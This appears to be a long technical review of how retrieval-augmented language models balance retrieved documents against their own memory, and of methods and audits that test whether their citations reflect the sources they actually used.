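It is still unclear why the fictitious documents are harder. Invented names may be difficult to read and copy, but when only numbers and dates were changed, Qwen3.5 35B still lost 4.5 points on questions whose answers stayed the same. If familiarity with the names were the main cause, scores should drop most on documents full of common names. Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship between how common the names were and the size of the drop in the one model they tested this way.

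### Choosing between two answers

If neither source is always right, a system could try to choose between them case by case. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, do this after the model has finished. The model answers once without documents ($y_D$) and once with 20 retrieved passages ($y_R$), and a formula picks one of the two. Let $\ell(y \mid x)$ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to answer $y$ after reading $x$, and let $q$ be the question and $P$ the passages. Then

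$$M_{\text{prior}} = \ell(y_R \mid q) - \ell(y_D \mid q),$$

$$M_{\text{bind}} = \big[\ell(y_R \mid q,P) - \ell(y_R \mid P)\big] - \big[\ell(y_D \mid q,P) - \ell(y_D \mid P)\big].$$

$M_{\text{prior}}$ measures how plausible the document-based answer is from the model's memory alone. $M_{\text{bind}}$ corrects for names that are likely only because the passages repeat them. Such a name has a high probability even without the question, so subtracting $\ell(y \mid P)$ leaves the part that depends on the question. The system uses $y_R$ if $M_{\text{prior}} + 0.5\,M_{\text{bind}} > -1.5$, and $y_D$ otherwise. If $M_{\text{bind}}$ is zero, the system keeps the document-based answer unless the model gives it a per-token probability more than about 4.5 times lower than that of the model's own answer.

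On two sets of multi-step questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 37.3 without documents and 36.3 with them. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. TrustMargin, a formula that chooses between the two answers, raised the score to 42.6. Always choosing the better answer would have scored about 50, so TrustMargin achieved 41% of the possible gain, and it achieved less for two smaller Llama models. When one answer was better than the other, it chose the better one in 60% to 78% of cases, where chance would give 50%. It can't help when both answers are wrong. If the system keeps the answer produced without documents, citing a retrieved passage for it would be post-rationalization.

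*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is writing. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which researchers associate with stored facts. SPARK multiplies each block's output by a number between 0 and 2, which a small added module computes for every token. Li and colleagues trained only these modules, by rewarding correct answers. If the model already knew the answer, they gave it a misleading passage and rewarded the remembered answer. If the model was wrong, they gave it a correct passage and rewarded the answer found there. They call this a "faithfulness" reward, although it taught their larger model, Qwen3 8B, to disregard the passage in 49% of its training examples.

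SPARK made Qwen3 8B better at giving correct answers from memory when a passage was misleading, but no better at using a correct passage when its memory was wrong. Averaged over six sets of questions, the model's F1 score rose from 40.5 to 52.0 in the first case and stayed at 66.1 in the second.

For their "misleading" passages, Li and colleagues chose retrieved text that resembled the question but did not contain the remembered answer. Such a passage may not contradict that answer. For example, one question asks which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, and the passage is about Peter Ford, who played for other clubs. Without SPARK, a smaller Qwen model replied "Unknown", which Li and colleagues count as a failure. With SPARK, it gave the remembered answer, "Manchester United".

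### When the document does not contain the answer

"Unknown" was a reasonable reply if the model's job was to report what the passage contained. It would have been correct in MemoReason, where the model must not use outside knowledge and must write "Cannot be determined" if the document does not settle the question. A model trained to fill gaps from memory, as in SPARK, might do badly on such questions, and one trained to decline would lose points on SPARK's questions.

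Declining to answer when the document has no answer is a separate skill from resolving a conflict. Suppose a customer asks the airline whether she can get a refund on a ticket bought with air miles, and the policy does not mention miles. The model may remember that other airlines return miles, and nothing in the document contradicts that, but the right reply is that the policy doesn't cover this. A test also has to include questions that the document does answer, because otherwise a program that always declined would score perfectly.

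Tighidet and colleagues see a hint, which they acknowledge is not statistically significant, that models decline more readily when the subject is fictitious. This might be expected, since the models have no memory of such a subject to draw on, but the paper's figures hardly show it. Some models declined more often on fictitious documents and others less often, and the average change over all nine models and four question types is about zero.

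Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, correctly declined at least 89% of the 400 questions it should have declined, even on famous subjects for which it probably remembered an answer. This minimum is inferred from its other scores. Sonnet answered 95.67% of the 1,200 questions about real documents correctly, which leaves 52 mistakes. Ten of these were on questions whose answers change in the fictitious versions, so at most 42 were failures to decline. The instructions made declining easier by giving the model the exact words to use.

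A system could instead decline to answer whenever the model's confidence is low. Longpre and colleagues found that their model was less confident on the altered passage than on the original in 74% of examples from its training questions, so a confidence threshold would catch many conflicts. But they point out that this only replaces wrong answers with missing ones, and the model still doesn't base its answers on the passage.

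### Which source should prevail?

So far "right" has meant whatever the experimenters knew to be true, but a model in use has to decide without that knowledge. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. From memory, the model is 90% confident in A. It then reads a document that gives B, from a collection whose documents are right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(B \mid \text{document gives } B) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68.$$

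The model should switch to B, though it would still have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. With two possible answers, B is more likely than A whenever the document's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in A. If the model were 99.9% confident in A, the same document would raise the probability of B to only about 2%. So it can be sensible to accept a dose of 45 mg and reject one of 300 mg.

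The calculation assumes that the 90% is accurate, meaning the model is right nine times out of ten when it is this confident. It also assumes that the memory and the document concern the same fact. The airline's model may have high confidence in a 30-day limit that it learned from other airlines, and a remembered price may be out of date. In such cases, high confidence is not evidence against the document.

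Longpre and colleagues argue that a model should follow the document. People expect an answer to agree with the retrieved text, and find the system hard to interpret when it does not. A model that relies on its memory instead also cannot keep up with changing facts. If the model follows its documents, an operator can correct its answers by correcting those documents.

Wu and colleagues disagree, arguing that retrieval regularly returns bad pages. They cite Google's AI summaries, which advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned erroneous or satirical pages. A model that always follows retrieved pages will repeat such errors, and anyone who can add a document to the collection can choose the answer.

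ClashEval's results allow a rough estimate of when weighing the document against memory works better than always following the document. Among conflicts in which only one of the two sources is right, let $w$ be the share in which it is the document. Always following the document is right in a share $w$ of these conflicts. A model with Claude Opus's rates is right in a share $0.90w + 0.59(1-w)$, which is higher only if $w$ is below about 86%. For GPT-4o the limit is about 77%. In the example above $w$ is 68%, so a model with Opus's rates would be right 80% of the time. That is better than always choosing B, because Opus could also use the size of the disagreement and its own varying confidence. But ClashEval's absurd values are easier to reject than most real errors, so the limits are probably lower in practice.

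Following the documents strictly therefore suits collections that are nearly always right when they conflict with the model's memory. The airline's policy is an extreme case, because it largely determines what the customer may have. Strict adherence also suits contracts, patient records, news from after the model's training, and requests to summarize a text, where the user wants to know what the text contains even if it is false. Weighing the documents against the model's memory suits searches of the open web, and questions about stable facts for which a wrong page could do harm, such as drug doses.

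In many conflicts, an even better response would be to report the document's answer with a warning, such as "The page gives a maximum of 300 mg, but this is far above the usual dose." The page still supports what the model says about it, and the reader learns about the disagreement. Models can't get credit for such a response on short-answer tests like MemoReason, which requires a single line containing only the answer.

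### Altered documents and ordinary ones

The TrustMargin tests used passages exactly as an ordinary search program returned them. The other experiments use documents that someone has edited or picked for the purpose, and editing can damage the grammar. Human graders judged 98% of Longpre and colleagues' original passages to be grammatical at the point of the answer, but only 84% of those given a new answer from elsewhere in the same dataset. This loss is avoidable, since passages with replacements chosen from Wikidata by popularity also scored 98%. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review of such experiments, reports that damaged grammar can lower a model's performance by itself, so a model that ignores a clumsy passage might have followed a well-written one.

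The text around a real error also tends to agree with it. If the airline's site still carries last year's policy, the old limit probably appears in the examples, help pages and booking emails too. An entity swap changes only one fact, so a passage about the First World War may still describe Europe after "Germany" has become "Taiwan". This makes an edited document easier to spot than an outdated one. Most of the tests also give the model a single document. When Wu and colleagues added four more, GPT-4o and Claude Opus took the wrong answer less often, but were less accurate overall and gave more answers that matched neither source.

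The rates in these experiments depend on which questions and documents the researchers chose. Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer at least three times out of five, which excludes those where its memory is weak and it would probably follow the document. Most versions of each document in ClashEval are false, far more than in a well-kept collection, so the rate at which models adopt wrong answers in that test does not predict how often a help desk will mislead its customers.

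Most importantly, the airline's documents usually agree with what the model remembers, if it remembers anything. In those cases, the model's behaviour when the two conflict is only indirect evidence of where its answer came from.

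## Experiments that test whether a cited document was used

If a refund policy and a help desk model's memory both give 90 days, the model's reply looks the same whichever one it used. To identify the source, researchers have planted phrases in documents that the model did not cite, removed documents from the context, and measured the model's internal activity while it wrote. Whether a citation can show where an answer came from depends on when the system attaches it.

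### Citing after the answer or along with it

Some systems look for sources only after the model has written its answer. The model may have answered from memory without seeing any documents, or it may have read passages that the later search doesn't use. Wallat and colleagues call the citations unfaithful by design in both cases, because the step that picks the source receives no information about how the model produced the sentence. It would cite the refund policy for "90 days" whether or not the model had read the policy. It may still pick a document that the model used, but only because that document resembles the answer.

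A model that generates citations along with its answer has the documents in its context, so the citations could reflect which documents it relied on, but they are not guaranteed to.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on four datasets, using eight methods, seven of them built on Llama 3.1 8B. *Coverage* is the share of a dataset's reference citations that appear in the output. *Correctness* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if most citations are right and few are missing.

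| Dataset | Cited afterwards: coverage | Cited afterwards: correctness | Cited while writing: coverage | Cited while writing: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 75% | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 78% | 12% | 65% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 99% | 26% | 97% | 27% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 74% | 75% | 27% | 94% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on every dataset, and citing while writing gave clearly better correctness only on FEVER. The FEVER figures are hard to interpret because a correctness of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, yet coverage, which Saxena and colleagues define in nearly the same words as recall, is 27%. Coverage was presumably counted differently. The methods also differ in their training, prompts or retrieval as well as in timing. Two library experts checked samples of the output and judged that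 the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations added during writing.

For high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. This is reasonable if the aim is to give readers as many relevant sources as possible to check. But all their measures compare citations with a reference list or with the claims, and none tests what the model used. An airline could not use citations chosen by a separate search program to check whether its help desk reads the policy.

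### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and that writes its own citations. They gave it 1,444 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, along with five Wikipedia passages for each question. The model listed the relevant passages, listed those it would cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote the answer again with citations. Because the model already had a complete answer in its context when it placed the citations, the procedure is closer to adding citations after answering than its usual classification suggests.

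The experiment then had four steps:

1. The researchers took a short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, such as "Carl Weathers" in the answer to who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
2. They appended the phrase to a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. They asked the question again with the altered passage in the context.
4. If the phrase reappeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

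In one case, researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage for the name, along with the two passages it had cited before the change.

| Altered passage | Cases | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but not cited the first time | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
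| Cited the first time for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

In their abstract, Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The experiment does not support that wording, because the 57% is a share of altered passages and excludes the model's original citations. A model that took every answer from the right passage and then cited every passage containing the same words would do very badly on this test, although its original citations were faithful. Another model might answer everything from memory and then search for a passage that supports the answer. It would ignore the planted phrases and get a perfect result without a single faithful citation. The 57% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use. It also excludes the cases in which the phrase did not reappear. As a share of all the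 altered passages, the three results are 9%, 39% and 35%.

The experiment shows that a few matching words are often enough for Command-R+ to add a citation. At the airline, a reply about refunds could cite the baggage rules because they also contain the words "90 days".

All this assumes that the altered passages do not support the answer. To check, Wallat and colleagues took each case in which the model had cited an altered passage and asked again with only that passage supplied. The model repeated the phrase in 16% of cases for random passages, 21% for relevant ones and 14% for those cited for something else. When they instead supplied all the originally cited passages, it repeated the phrase in 30%, 41% and 40% of cases, respectively. They had expected a much wider gap, with rates close to zero for the altered passages, but still concluded that most of these passages did not contain the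 claim.

That conclusion is probably right, but the check is weaker than it looks. The altered passages still did a third to a half as well as the real sources, possibly because the model remembered the answer or the planted words hinted at it. Asking the questions without any documents would have shown how much came from memory.

### A repeat of the experiment with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, planting four consecutive words from each cited sentence. They also asked how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted words. This rate is zero for a passage that was already in the context and uncited, because removing the four words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

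The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited the altered versions somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had cited all of these passages before the planting. When only citations for the sentence in question are counted, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. The original experiment also counted only citations for the planted phrase, so its 55% avoids the more serious problem of including citations from elsewhere in the answer.

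When the words were planted in a relevant but uncited passage, the model switched its citation to that passage in 14.0% of cases on NaturalQuestions (52 of 371), well below the 57% for Command-R+. The two tests used different citation rules as well as different models. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only by replacing the original source, whereas Command-R+ could cite both. The rate also depended on the material. It was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions and only 2.9% on a set of web texts, so a single rate can't describe a model.

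Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as about one unfaithful citation in seven, a figure with the same flaw as the 57%. They also acknowledge that a model citing an altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words really are there. In one of their examples, the question asks who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the altered passage is a plot summary of a Batman cartoon about the Joker, with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end. A person who read only that passage might well conclude that Heath Ledger plays the Joker.

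They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model did, with differences between −1.6 and +4.3 points. Only one difference was statistically significant, with the agent three points worse. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, and they might cite differently when they choose their own sources. Still, one would expect this result because the reward ignored citations.

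Neither version of the experiment can show where an answer came from. The model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the article about him both times, then chosen its marker by matching words.

### Removing documents

A more direct test of influence is to remove a document and check whether the model would still have written the same answer. Doing this for one source at a time is called *leave-one-out*, and it needs a separate run of the model for each source. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that needs fewer runs and removes many randomly chosen sources at once. The sources it removes are usually individual sentences from the documents.

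Let $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ stays in the context and $v_i = 0$ if it is removed, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it sees only the remaining sentences. After a few dozen random removals, ContextCite fits the formula

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The formula uses log-odds because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the reply about 90 days is 95% likely whenever the policy's key sentence is present and 5% likely whenever it is absent. Adding the sentence then raises the log-odds from −2.9 to +2.9, so its weight is about 5.9.

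ContextCite fits its weights with LASSO, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods for two small models on three datasets. Scores based on the model's attention, a measure of which words it draws on, came close for one model but did poorly for the other.

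ContextCite runs after the answer is complete and, unlike a search for matching passages, asks the same model the question again. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting passages would miss. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the context, it ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite's scores depend on the exact words of the answer, though. If removing a source sentence would lead the model to write "three months" instead of "90 days", the probability of the original wording falls even though the claim is nearly the same. When ContextCite scores one sentence of a longer reply, it leaves the earlier sentences in place. If the reply begins "Our limit is 90 days." and continues "So you can still apply on day 45.", the second sentence remains likely without the policy because the first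 states the limit. The policy would get little credit for the second sentence, although the whole reply depends on it.

Later work has mostly focused on reducing the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by using a smaller model to discard sources that are unlikely to matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) builds on ContextCite and uses the model's attention.

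### When either source would have been enough

Suppose that the airline's policy and its help page both give the 90-day limit, and that the model would answer correctly with either document but not without both. Removing just one doesn't change the answer, because the other still gives the limit. Leave-one-out therefore gives both documents a score of zero, as if the model had used neither.

Random removal does better. Write 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it does not. When the policy is present, the result is always 1. When the policy is absent, it is 1 only if the help page is present, which happens half the time. The policy's average effect is therefore $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, the help page's is the same, and the best linear fit to the four possible combinations is

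$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 v_{\text{policy}} + \tfrac12 v_{\text{help}}.$$

The weighted sum correctly shows that both documents matter. But it predicts 1.25 with both present and 0.25 with neither, instead of the real values of 1 and 0, because a sum cannot represent "either is enough". ContextCite works on log-odds, but a sum of weights has the same problem there.

More copies make the problem worse. With $n$ documents that would each suffice, a document makes a difference only if all the others are missing, so its average effect is $1/2^{\,n-1}$. If all five retrieved passages contain the limit, each has an average effect of 1/16. A random removal has a 1 in 32 chance of taking out all five, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 removals does. The answer would then stay the same in every test, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that it came from memory.

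A common alternative is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. One adds the documents in every possible order and averages how much each document changes the result when it is added. With two interchangeable documents, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each averages 1/2. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two interchangeable AI models, and the calculation is the same for documents. Five interchangeable passages get 1/5 each, which is much easier to detect than 1/16.

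A document that would have been enough alone can still get a low Shapley score if it has many duplicates. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because a platform that pays writers by Shapley value would reward original material. But an auditor can't tell from a low score whether a document contributed little or had duplicates. The calculation also needs a result for every subset of the documents, which means 32 runs for five documents and more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that its Shapley method assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because passages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the amount of computation by having a language model do some of the scoring.

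The same difficulty arises when several agents work on a task. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer. Leave-one-out gives none of them credit, because removing any one agent leaves two that still give that answer.

If an auditor knows where all the copies of a fact are, the simplest solution is to remove them together. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) does this for 157 facts in long documents with text and charts, and counts the answers that survive masking one copy but not masking all of them. An ordinary removal test would miss that these answers depend on the document. The paper also finds that one benchmark for such tests contains too few of these cases. The benchmark's builders masked one part of the page at a time and discarded questions with ambiguous results. They kept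 78 of 115 questions whose answer appeared once (68%), but only 11 of 30 whose answer also appeared elsewhere (37%). Methods that look accurate on the benchmark may therefore do worse on a company's files, where important rules often appear in several places.

The model's memory can also be the second sufficient source, and removing documents from the context does not remove it. If the model remembers the airline's 90-day limit, it still gives that answer without the policy, so the policy gets a weight of zero even if the model used it the first time. A weight of zero therefore shows that the policy was not necessary, but not whether the model used it.

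In practice, the policy might still have some effect on the probability of the answer. If removing the policy lowers that probability from 99% to 90%, the odds fall by a factor of 11, but the model would very likely give the same answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant only if removing it changes the probability by at least a factor of two, so the policy would not qualify. The definition of citation faithfulness requires the document to have affected the claim, but does not specify how large the effect must be.

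A large drop is better evidence that the model needed the document, but the prompt can cause a large drop even if the model did not need it. Khan and Bhuyan, like many operators, told their model to say "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. A model given this instruction may decline to answer when the policy is missing, even if it would have written the 90 days from memory with the policy present. Removal tests are most reliable for facts the model could not have learned in training, which include much of what companies put into their own document collections.

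### Measurements inside the model

The model presumably computes an answer differently when it comes from memory than when it comes from a document, which is the main reason to look inside. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, its *internal state*, which every layer updates. Each layer has two parts. *Attention heads* bring in information from other positions, and can therefore copy a name from a retrieved passage into the answer. The feed-forward block, which SPARK adjusts, works on one position at a time. Altering these blocks can change the facts that a model states, which is one reason why researchers associate them with memory. If $x^{(l)}$ is the state after layer $l$, then

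$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + v_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} + v_{\text{ffn}}^{(l)},$$

where the last two terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward block. A researcher can therefore measure the two separately.

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) used this to detect wrong citations. They had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write long reports from up to 15 documents, and took four measurements each time a model wrote the number of a cited document.

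| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | how similar the state at the citation is to the states of the document words that the model attends to |
| Attention-sink use | how much attention goes to the first token of the input, which may help the model combine information |
| Parametric force | the size of the feed-forward contribution, $\lVert v_{\text{ffn}} \rVert$ |
| Pathway alignment | the cosine of the angle between $v_{\text{attn}}$ and $v_{\text{ffn}}$: near 1 if they push the same way, near 0 if they are unrelated, negative if they oppose each other |

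Dassen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to tell right citations from wrong ones using these scores. Its best *AUC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong citation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger. Guessing would give 0.5. On the larger model, FACTUM's best result was 20% higher than that of an earlier detector, ReDeEP, which reached 0.613 with its best classifier. The paper reports improvements of up to 37.5%, but that figure compares FACTUM's best result with ReDeEP's worst choice of classifier. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text was under the model's own predictions, reached 0.670.

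The detector is not accurate enough to support a warning that readers would trust. It found 69% of the larger model's wrong citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were wrong. About 19% of all that model's citations were wrong (107 of 572), so a flagged citation was less than twice as likely to be wrong as one picked at random.

FACTUM uses internal measurements to predict whether a cited document supports the claim, not whether the model used the document. Another language model labelled the citations in the training data, and it agreed fairly well with human assessors on a sample of 100. If a model remembers the 90-day limit and cites the policy without having used it, the citation is still labelled correct, and the classifier learns to classify such citations as correct.

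Correct citations tended to come with a larger feed-forward contribution, which is surprising if errors arise because models rely too much on memory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory helps the model confirm what it reads. Another possibility is that well-known facts are both easier to cite correctly and more likely to produce a strong response in the feed-forward blocks, in which case the response may not help the model cite correctly. Pathway alignment was also inconsistent between models. In the smaller model, correct citations had higher alignment with all three types of classifier. In the larger model, they had higher alignment with two and lower alignment with the third, which was the most accurate.

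FACTUM's classifier is a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some property from a model's internal state. Researchers could try to train a probe to detect whether an answer came from a document. The labels for its training examples would have to come from experiments, because reading an answer alone doesn't show where it came from. For instance, the document could contradict the model's memory, so that the answer shows which one the model used. A probe trained on such conflicts might work well on them but fail on ordinary questions, where the document and memory agree and there is no independent way to check the probe's predictions.

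### Changing the internal state

Correlations like these cannot show that an internal signal has any effect on the answer or the citation. van Dort and Heuss tested for such effects in Llama 3.1 8B with *activation patching*, which means copying part of the internal state from one run of a model into another. They asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contains the answer and once with an unrelated one. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant. For each part that they copied, they measured how much more the model now preferred to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence:

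$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{preference after copying} - \text{preference with unrelated document}}{\text{preference with relevant document} - \text{preference with unrelated document}}$$

A score of 0 means that the copied part made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the citation.

Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or destroy the citation. Apparently the model marks the name as already seen in the document, and this mark later makes it more likely to cite. Citing was also easier to disrupt than to restore, since disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but no head could restore more than about 30% by itself.

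Multiplying the output of the important components by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no change in answer accuracy. An operator could therefore make this model cite far more often without changing where its answers come from. van Dort and Heuss also found that the internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the citation. They take this as a sign that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites.

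This is better evidence than a correlation, but it concerns the decision to cite. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how far citing and answering rely on the same process. Another result suggests some overlap: when they amplified the same components on harder questions with several documents, the share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%, so what they found in the simple setting explains little of how the model cites in realistic ones.

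A further experiment would leave the policy in the context but block the attention heads that carry its contents to the answer. If the model no longer wrote "90 days", those heads would have been necessary for the answer. But if the model had also memorized the limit, its feed-forward blocks might supply the number, and it would still write "90 days", just as it does when the policy is removed. Such experiments also require full access to the model. Even ContextCite needs the probability of a given text, which many commercial services do not provide. People who study AI search products from the outside usually have only the answers and the pages they link to.

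## Audits of AI search products and the people who use them

An outside auditor of a product such as ChatGPT or Perplexity can only ask questions, read the answers and open the links. The auditor can then check whether a linked page exists and whether it supports the answer, and a user could do the same.

### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the results in March. The researchers took the excerpts from ten articles at each of 20 publishers, and used only those for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They checked by hand whether each reply gave the right article, publisher and link.

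The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%. Few replies indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but it signalled uncertainty in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles than their free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

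Even when the tools identified an article correctly, they often gave a useless link. In Grok 3's replies, 154 citations led to error pages, and the tool often invented an address for an article it had named correctly. Other links led to copies on Yahoo News or AOL. Linking to a copy harms the publisher more than the reader, because the copy supports a quotation as well as the original does.

Access to the articles explains only some of these results. Publishers can use a robots.txt file to ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, yet Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. It may have found copies or quotations elsewhere. Half of the publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct response. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the newspaper's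 owner has a partnership with OpenAI.

The task resembles adding citations to a finished answer, since the tool receives a text and has to find its source. It does not measure how often the same tools misreport a page when someone asks an ordinary question, and Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that the design may not reflect typical use.

### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested such questions a few months later. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, the participants used the free versions and collected answers to 30 shared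 questions, plus optional local ones, between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the graders found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. A fifth of the answers had major inaccuracies. Several assistants, for instance, still named Francis as pope in late May, although he had died in April.

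Gemini accounts for much of the 45% overall rate of significant problems. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers and sourcing problems in 72%, while none of the other three products exceeded 37% overall or reached 25% for sourcing. If each product supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for any significant problem, since (4 × 45 − 76) / 3 ≈ 35, and about 17% for sourcing. The widely repeated figure of "nearly a third" for sourcing problems is therefore far below Gemini's rate and above the rate of each of the other three.

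The EBU toolkit that accompanies the study lists several sourcing faults, including unverifiable claims about where information came from and wrong attribution of republished articles, so the study's figure is not a count of unsupported claims. The graders worked for broadcasters that have a stake in the result because they want regulators to act on how assistants use their news. But as journalists, the graders are well placed to notice when an answer distorts their own outlet's story. Many of the broadcasters lifted their usual blocks on AI crawlers for the test, so the assistants may have had better access than they normally do.

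A test from February 2026 found much higher accuracy. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day for two weeks from that day's BBC reports in six regional services, and put all 2,100 to six chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Across all six chatbots, 12% of answers were wrong (1,497 of 12,600). Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, GPT-5 answered correctly 19% of the time and Grok 4 70%.

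Most of the errors arose before the model began to answer. Three language models sorted the wrong answers by cause, and attributed 39% to failing to find relevant material and 33% to using a related source with different facts. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The site supported that answer, so an audit of citations would probably have passed it. The Stanford test counted it as wrong because the question was about the BBC's figure.

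The links are weak evidence of where the correct answers came from. Every question came from a BBC article, but GPT-5 linked to the BBC in only 0.2% of its responses, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. GPT-5 may have found the same facts at other outlets or used the BBC's text without linking to it. The researchers think the gap reflects the BBC's ban on unauthorised scraping at least as much as the quality of each product's search.

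A reputable source does not guarantee a correct answer. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources that chatbots cited were rated "generally credible", but the best setup scored only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to 0.90 when the researchers supplied selected evidence. Forum AI, a startup that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots in a 2026 study, claimed that the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. However, the company graded the answers with its own AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

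### Sources that do not exist and sources that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, or because a real source does not contain the claim. Web search should mostly prevent the first failure, since the product can copy an address from its search results. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) graded the two failures separately.

Fan and colleagues' benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each reply, so each conversation has three turns. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and all 200 programming questions. They drew up to five claims from each reply, and an LLM judge searched for the cited source, read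 its text (including PDFs) and checked it against the claim. For programming, the judge looked for packages and functions that do not exist, and counted the whole reply as wrong if it found one.

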